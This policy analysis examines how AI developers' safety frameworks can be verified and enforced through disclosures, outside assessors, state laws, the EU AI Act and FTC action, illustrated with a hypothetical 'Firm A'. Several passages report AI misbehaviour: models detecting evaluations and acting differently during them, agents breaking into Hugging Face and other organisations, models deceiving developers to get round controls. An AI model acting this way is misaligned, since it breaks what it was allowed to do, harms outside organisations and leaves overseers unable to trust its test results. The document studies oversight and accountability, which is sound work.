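| Disclosure | A Risk Report every three to six months | Test results and reasoning for major releases | Aims to tell governments about a serious risk it has not dealt with | Whether and when a report appears |
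| Outside review | Compulsory for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available | Optional | Whether a review exists, but rarely whether one was due |
| Pause | If Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched | At the "Critical" level, until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | No release until the company accepts the safety case | Almost nothing that happens inside the company |

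The disclosure clauses are the easiest to test. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. Anyone can check the date of the latest report, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction. OpenAI's disclosure duty covers "major deployments", so a dispute about a missing report can become a dispute about whether the release was major.

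Outsiders can also test some safeguards. A researcher who easily got past Anthropic's filters would have good evidence that they were weak, but proving a breach would require a comparison with the original filters. OpenAI's standard has no such reference point, so two competent people could disagree about whether the same safeguards minimized the risk sufficiently.

The thresholds depend even more on judgement. Automated tests indicate whether an OpenAI model has crossed one, but the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and may recommend further research instead. Checking Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires figures on costs and progress that only its staff have. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if the overall pace of progress was constant, even if progress would have been much slower without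 AI tools.

Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, a difficulty that no rating agency had. He argues that full access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training logs does not solve this. When a model underperforms in this way, OpenAI's framework requires better testing methods or a cautious estimate of the model's real ability. That is sensible, but the developer then has to make another judgement that outsiders can dispute.

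Under OpenAI's wording, Firm A could have skipped its outside test, explained that it had seen no need for one, and broken no promise. Anthropic's wording requires a full external review only if the company concludes both that a model is highly capable and that the company's redactions would stop readers from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of Anthropic's shareholders that elects some of its directors, can request a review at other times.

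### The power to amend

A developer can also change its promise. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give the public advance notice. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, it issued a complete rewrite and four amendments.

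Some of these amendments strengthened outside checks. In April the trust gained the power to request reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The July version, however, weakened the requirement for internal access. Anthropic must now share the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

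An amendment can also remove the rule that a company has just broken. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The new policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests and that the lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be true. But an arbitrator or regulator would normally decide whether the firm had broken the existing rule before anyone discussed improving it.

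The most important change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to follow the industry recommendations on its own. The first version had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

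Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

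Anthropic's reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Han and colleagues' model of racing developers gives the argument some support, since the most successful strategy in the model was often to act safely only with partners in the pact.

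Critics replied that the old pledge had been unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant it to depend on competitors, it could have written that in 2023. They seem right about the text. If a company drops a pledge when keeping it might become expensive, readers have less reason to trust its next one. Anthropic's economic argument may be good, but the company could have made it just as well when it wrote the original pledge.

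The new conditions are also very hard to test. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether the conditions apply. An outsider would have to establish what Anthropic knew about its competitors' secret models, then show that this amounted to "clear" or "strong" evidence. The old pledge also depended on Anthropic's judgement, but if the company announced that a model had crossed a threshold and released it without the required safeguards, everyone could see the breach.

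On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the company adopted a rewritten policy that sets the research threshold at replacing its entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid the old rule. It had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the new policy continues that work.

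OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than that developer and find that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. The announcement would at least make the change visible. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

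### Scores for keeping promises

CESR could compare the rating agencies' written codes with IOSCO's but could not inspect the agencies' files. Similarly, researchers studying AI companies' commitments can score only what the companies disclose.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues published a study of the eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House since July 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave each company credit for what it had made public. According to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, the average score was 53 percent. The seven companies that signed first, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent.

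| Commitment | Average score | Companies with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% | 11 of 16 |
| Helping outsiders find and report flaws | 34.4% | 8 of 16 |
| Watermarking AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 |
| Testing models by attacking them | 62% | 3 of 16 |
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 |

A company that scored zero for security may still have good defences that it kept secret, since describing them could help a thief. The low score for outside reporting is more worrying for enforcement, because a company can invite people to report flaws without revealing anything sensitive. Half of the companies earned no credit for doing so.

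For the Seoul commitments, the closest equivalent is a 2025 assessment by Lily Stelling and colleagues of the twelve frameworks that companies published after the summit. It applied 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. They could have reached 52 percent by copying the best practices in one another's frameworks. Common weaknesses included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear thresholds for pausing development. The scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them.

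### Disputed breaches

A late safety report should be the easiest breach to prove, but proof is harder when the company itself decides how to classify the model. In the 2023 commitments, Google promised to publish reports on its significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card, which describes a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no separate safety report, because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. The dates were clear in both cases, but no outside body was responsible for deciding whether the Gemini release was "experimental" or whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model.

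In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the High level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the group said this should have triggered special protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI called that reading wrong but described the framework's wording as "ambiguous", and had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model.

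The argument concerns two columns of a table in OpenAI's framework. The column of safeguards for High cybersecurity lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, without further conditions. The next column describes the danger, including models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI took this to mean that a model without such autonomy did not need the extra safeguards.

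The Midas Project has the better reading of the safeguards column, where any exception would be expected to appear. Elsewhere, the framework says that a model with High capability in any category requires a report on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a safeguard should apply only when the danger it addresses is present. But it gave this interpretation when it released the model, and nobody outside the company had to approve it. Even if the Midas Project is right about the wording, the clause concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so proving a breach would also require internal records. The legal part of the complaint depends on California's rules for frontier developers.

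A larger dispute followed in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, given only a general instruction, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet this test. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" supported that view.

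Proving that the July model was Critical would mean deciding whether Hugging Face was well defended, whether the attack method was new and how much direction the agents had received. OpenAI never publicly accepted that the model was Critical. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said that it "cannot rule out" that level for Astra, a different model that had not taken part in the attack. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, which implies that the July model had not qualified.

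Astra's release began two days later. This may not have broken the framework, because the halt applies only until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, and the clause does not require it to publish them before work resumes. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In mid-August it was still rewriting the framework, although it had a model that might already have reached that level. The unfinished update is poor evidence of a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a commitment, but it left outsiders without a detailed Critical standard to check against.

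### How breaches come to light

The lapses Anthropic disclosed in 2024 are among the few that a developer has plainly admitted, and most were small matters of timing and method. Self-disclosure can reveal things outsiders could not see, such as the date of an internal test, but it is also the source most likely to leave out a breach that would embarrass the company.

Employees are better placed than customers to notice serious breaches. Anthropic lets them report anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and promises protection from retaliation. Its board receives an update every quarter. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board but only "may" tell the public. OpenAI also investigates employees' concerns about its framework and lets them request a summary of test results, with limits for highly sensitive information. Under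 either system, the company can correct a breach without any outsider learning of it.

Some incidents in 2026 came to light within days, but at least one took months. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its agents probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not identify them until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

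Hugging Face could report the break-in because it saw signs of the attack on its own systems. Firm A's missing test leaves no victim who could report it. The case is closer to the disputes over late reports and misalignment safeguards, in which outsiders compared a company's publications with its promises. Journalists helped by asking the company for its interpretation and printing the answer. Such comparisons work when the published documents contradict each other, but fail when the company publishes a false statement or nothing.

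Outside investigators can look further, but they may be unable to review all the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. By comparison, the SEC's examination of the rating agencies took about 50 people ten months.

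### The outside checkers

Developers promised more access that autumn. On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September, the Trump administration and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

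OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, and OpenAI presented their work as support for its commitments under the accord. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

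OpenAI says that, depending on the project, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

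This is less than employee-level access. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying a similar question, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment would be narrower. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the project and thought the four organisations credible, but considered it a retreat from Altman's pledge. Some limits are reasonable, since each additional person with access to model weights adds a risk of a leak, but that is a weaker justification for a list of approved interviewees.

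The terms also affect what the assessors can prove in public. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

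For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning with METR, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers of its Risk Reports.

| Checker | Access | Payment and conflicts | Right to publish | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
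| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and approved staff | OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | OpenAI |
| METR's risk report | Internal models and private information from developers | METR does not charge developers for its evaluations | A public report, with developers' approval for private information | Each developer |
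| Anthropic's external reviewers | An almost unredacted Risk Report and answers to some questions | No financial interest in Anthropic, and income that does not depend entirely on such companies | Free to criticise, but not to reveal confidential information | Anthropic |

Anthropic's conditions for reviewers address the issuer-pays problem more directly than most certification schemes do, although they don't forbid a fee. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. The main weakness is timing, because reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment. The company can also release new models between reports, so a critical review may appear after the company has made the decision in question.

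None of OpenAI's four assessors has to decide whether the company has kept its framework. Apollo might find that a safeguard works badly without asking whether OpenAI had promised a better one. Another provision of Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring a finding of breach. An outside organisation checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but the provision does not require Anthropic to publish the result. California's registered auditors will have to make such a finding, but registration is not compulsory until 2029.

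By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had its agreements in place, but its assessors had not yet reported, and Apollo's four months would run into 2027. Press coverage of OpenAI's programme mentioned Anthropic's only as a pledge. Each company still made the final decision on its own releases. OpenAI used that power cautiously at times. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites pauses in training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. These are good signs about its managers' intentions that autumn, but they do not allow anyone else to establish when a pause is due.

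### Firm A with an assessor in the building

Suppose Firm A admits an embedded assessor on Apollo's terms before it skips the outside test. Three employees know that the test is missing, and each would say so if asked. Firm A approves 20 percent of its staff for interviews. If it chose them at random, the chance that the list included at least one of the three would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

If Firm A chooses the list, it can leave out all three and reduce the chance to zero. An assessor who picked the interviewees would be more useful than one given a much longer list by Firm A.

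An assessor who heard that the test was missing could confirm this without Firm A's help by asking the organisation that should have run it. The organisation's confirmation would practically prove the breach.

The assessor could not stop the launch, so Firm A would still profit from the breach unless publication cost it more than the $300 million it gained. If the market loss is $497 million, as estimated earlier, raising the chance of discovery from 50 to 80 percent would increase the expected loss from about $249 million to $398 million, enough to deter the breach. This calculation assumes that customers would react just as strongly to a report published months after the launch.

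## What the law can now do when an AI developer breaks its own framework

An embedded assessor can expose Firm A's missing test but cannot punish the company for it. California's attorney general has had that power since 1 January 2026, under a law that requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes separate duties with much larger fines. American authorities can also treat a broken public promise as deception, even if no AI law covers it.

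### Three state laws on one template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The words "comply with" let the state penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its framework that the law did not require it to make.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models used only internally. But the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each subject. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them, which leaves less room for vague text.

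Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to use the same core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly outside audit, which has no equivalent in the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

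| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Duty to follow their own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Who can seek penalties for a breach | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
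| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

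Lawmakers reduced the penalties in these laws before finalizing them. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's original ceilings as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California also added an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so an honest mistake about what the framework required could still be a violation.

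The duty to report incidents is narrow. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The only other kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 would depend on what the agents did to OpenAI's own controls, which outsiders can hardly judge.

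SB 53's other provisions do more to help detect violations. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

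Illinois goes furthest in determining whether a developer has broken its own framework. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its framework. Within 30 days, the developer must publish the report, with any permitted redactions, and send a copy to the state. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The fine for skipping the first audit can't exceed $1 million.

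New York and Illinois will also bar large developers from operating a model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### The European Union's code and the law behind it

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they train them. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models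 that were already on sale.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer can sign it and use its adherence to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance by other means. Unlike the official standards for toys, the Code creates no legal presumption of compliance. The AI Act reserves that presumption for official European standards, and developers can rely on the Code until those standards exist.

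Even if a signatory breaks the Code, the European Commission therefore still has to establish that it breached the Act. But a signatory that skips a step the Code requires loses its easiest way of showing that it complied with the Act.

The Code also sets a minimum for what a framework must promise. Developers of the riskiest models must write a safety and security framework, follow it, and give the Commission's AI Office access to it. They must send the office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched and could not find a suitable evaluator.

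More than two dozen companies signed the Code in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

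Until then the Commission mostly prepared for enforcement. It published guidelines on which models the duties cover, approved the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and promised signatories a cooperative first year. A fine in the first few months of enforcement was unlikely, because the Commission must first investigate, send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply.

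### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a 1914 statute, amended in 1938, that lets it stop deceptive business practices. Under the policy the FTC adopted in 1983, it has to show three things:

- the company made a statement, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead customers;
- customers who took the statement that way were acting reasonably;
- the statement was material, meaning likely to affect what customers chose.

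The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt. This helps in a case about a missing safety test, which may have no identifiable victim. The second and third points are harder to prove. A customer can reasonably rely on a promise to have every model tested, but much less on an "aim" to do so. The developer could also argue that its customers chose the model for its price and ability and never read the framework.

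Privacy policies provide the closest precedent. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking several public promises about users' data. According to one charge, Facebook claimed to verify the security of certain apps but checked them no more carefully than others. Facebook settled without a fine but accepted an order requiring regular outside assessments of its privacy practices for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for violating that order.

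The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties for each violation of that order. Google's $22.5 million payment in 2012 followed this pattern. A developer may therefore pay little directly for its first broken promise but could pay heavily for the second.

The FTC is investigating AI developers over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September 2026 that the agency had confirmed the inquiry, which it opened in the summer. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic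 following safety failures*). Investigators would need these records to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

### The states go to court

State attorneys general have moved faster, mostly with older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*,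 2026).

These suits are mainly about a consumer product, so they will reveal little about whether a court would enforce a safety framework. Their demands are more relevant. The states want penalties and orders against misleading safety claims (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)). They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that the models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's most advanced work unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Either order would hurt OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

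California's investigation relates more directly to a developer's safety promises. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced at the end of September that the department was seeking more information about the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing the information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

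On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office said the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit also alleges deceptive safety claims. OpenAI had described the attack as a "warning shot" and promised more secure test environments.

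California's older law on unfair business practices caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but it has an advantage over SB 53 because courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, counting roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. SB 53 expressly preserves such older remedies, so California can use both laws if it suspects a developer has broken its framework.

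### Firm A under each law

Firm A has a turnover of $10 billion, so the state laws cover it if its model is large enough. But it could argue that its promise doesn't address a risk that SB 53 covers. SB 53 defines a framework as measures against catastrophic risk, and its list of such risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The list doesn't include helping a human hacker, which is what Firm A's cyber safeguards are meant to prevent. The attorney general could answer that the same safeguards also block attacks that a hacker starts and the model then completes alone, and this answer would probably succeed if the model is a modern AI agent.

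Suppose it does. As before, Firm A gains $300 million from the breach and would lose $497 million if its customers found out. The table shows the chance of market discovery needed to deter Firm A at different fines.

| Law | Fine | Chance needed if the fine is certain | Chance needed if the fine has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 60.1% | 60.2% |
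| New York or Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| New York, 21 days counted separately | $61 million | 48.1% | 54.2% |
| AI Act | $300 million | Any chance is enough | 30.2% |

A $1 million fine makes almost no difference, even if Firm A is certain to pay it. The result depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which the state laws leave open. Firm A might face one charge for the missing test and another for the misleading release report, or a court might count each day of the three-week lead as a separate violation. In New York, the first penalty and 20 later ones would then total $61 million. Under the original ceilings, the total would have been $610 million, enough to deter Firm A if it had a 50% chance of being fined.

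The maximum European fine, 3 percent of turnover, happens to equal Firm A's gain. If there is a 30 percent chance that the market finds out, the expected market loss is $149 million, and the Commission must succeed just over half the time:

q > (300 − 149)/300 ≈ 50 percent

If Firm A pays the fine two years after the launch, the fine costs it only $248 million in present value at a 10 percent discount rate. To deter the firm, the Commission would then have to succeed about 61 percent of the time. It would also have to impose the maximum fine, which it might reserve for worse breaches.

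The legal argument would depend on whether Firm A had signed the Code. If it had, skipping outside testing would be hard to justify under the Code unless an exception applied. If it had not, it could argue that its own tests met the Act's duty to evaluate the model, and the Commission would need experts to show otherwise.

Orders could affect Firm A more than fines would. If its gain builds up evenly over the three weeks, it earns about $14 million a day from being early. An order that took the model off the market after one week would leave it with $100 million, and a 20 percent chance of market discovery would then be enough to deter it. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, although acting within a week would be very fast. SB 53 provides only for fines, but a California court can order a company to stop an unfair practice under the older law.

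The FTC would probably start with an order too. The order could require Firm A to prove for 20 years that outsiders had tested each new model. It would come too late to recover the $300 million, but it would make another breach much riskier for the firm.

SB 53's disclosure rules could be a stronger deterrent than its fine, because Firm A's release report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. As with the standard disclosures that Tomei and colleagues proposed, having to report this accurately could be enough to deter the breach if customers read the report. A misleading report would be a further violation, but the fine for that is also at most $1 million.

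SB 53 may not stop Firm A from deleting the promise just before the launch. It gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public might learn of the deletion only after Firm A's three-week lead had ended. The attorney general could argue that a developer must follow its published framework until it publishes another. The law's wording supports that argument but doesn't settle the question. A rule that no change takes effect before publication would prevent Firm A from dropping the promise unannounced, and Anthropic already follows such a rule under its own policy.

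### Whether developers will promise less

The Standard & Poor's case gave lawyers a reason to choose weaker wording, and liability for broken frameworks could have the same effect. The danger is greatest where the law enforces only what the firm chose to write. In California, a developer could replace "an outside organisation will test every model" with "we consider outside testing where appropriate" and still describe its approach to outside testing. It would gain less from weakening the wording under the AI Act, because it would still have to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk.

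This effect should be weaker where fines are small. A clause that helps win one large customer may well be worth more than the $1 million fine it could bring. A company's lawyers have more reason to remove firm promises if the company could face an order or a penalty for each misled customer.

The clearest sign of caution so far is Anthropic's decision to separate its SB 53 compliance framework from its voluntary policy. It published the framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thought best practice should be. This lets a company keep ambitious aims in one document and legally safer text in another. The separation may not fully protect the company, however, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content rather than its title, and a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks could fit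 that definition. The law's ban on false statements about how a developer manages those risks applies in any case.

Two months later Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The timing fits the theory that liability discourages promises, but Anthropic's stated reason was competition from less careful developers. Anthropic had supported SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, and some of the company's later amendments strengthened outside review. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote many of their qualifications before Governor Newsom signed the law, so the law can't have directly caused those, although the companies may have expected some legislation.

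Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to promise little by setting a minimum that developers must promise. New York has taken a small step by letting its new AI office write rules and ask developers for more information. A state could also require outside testing directly, much as Illinois requires an audit of compliance.

### Federal efforts to override the states

Congress could still replace all of this with a weaker or stronger law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to attach similar limits to the annual defence bill also failed.

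In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. New York enacted the RAISE Act anyway. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Even an unsuccessful suit could delay enforcement, and a state might hesitate to risk its broadband funding to collect a $1 million fine.

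Bills to regulate developers nationally have done no better. In December 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a federal office to oversee safeguards against the most extreme risks from advanced models, but the bill expired with that Congress a few weeks later. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Their bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day would cost Firm A only $21 million over three weeks, so the ban on release would matter much more.

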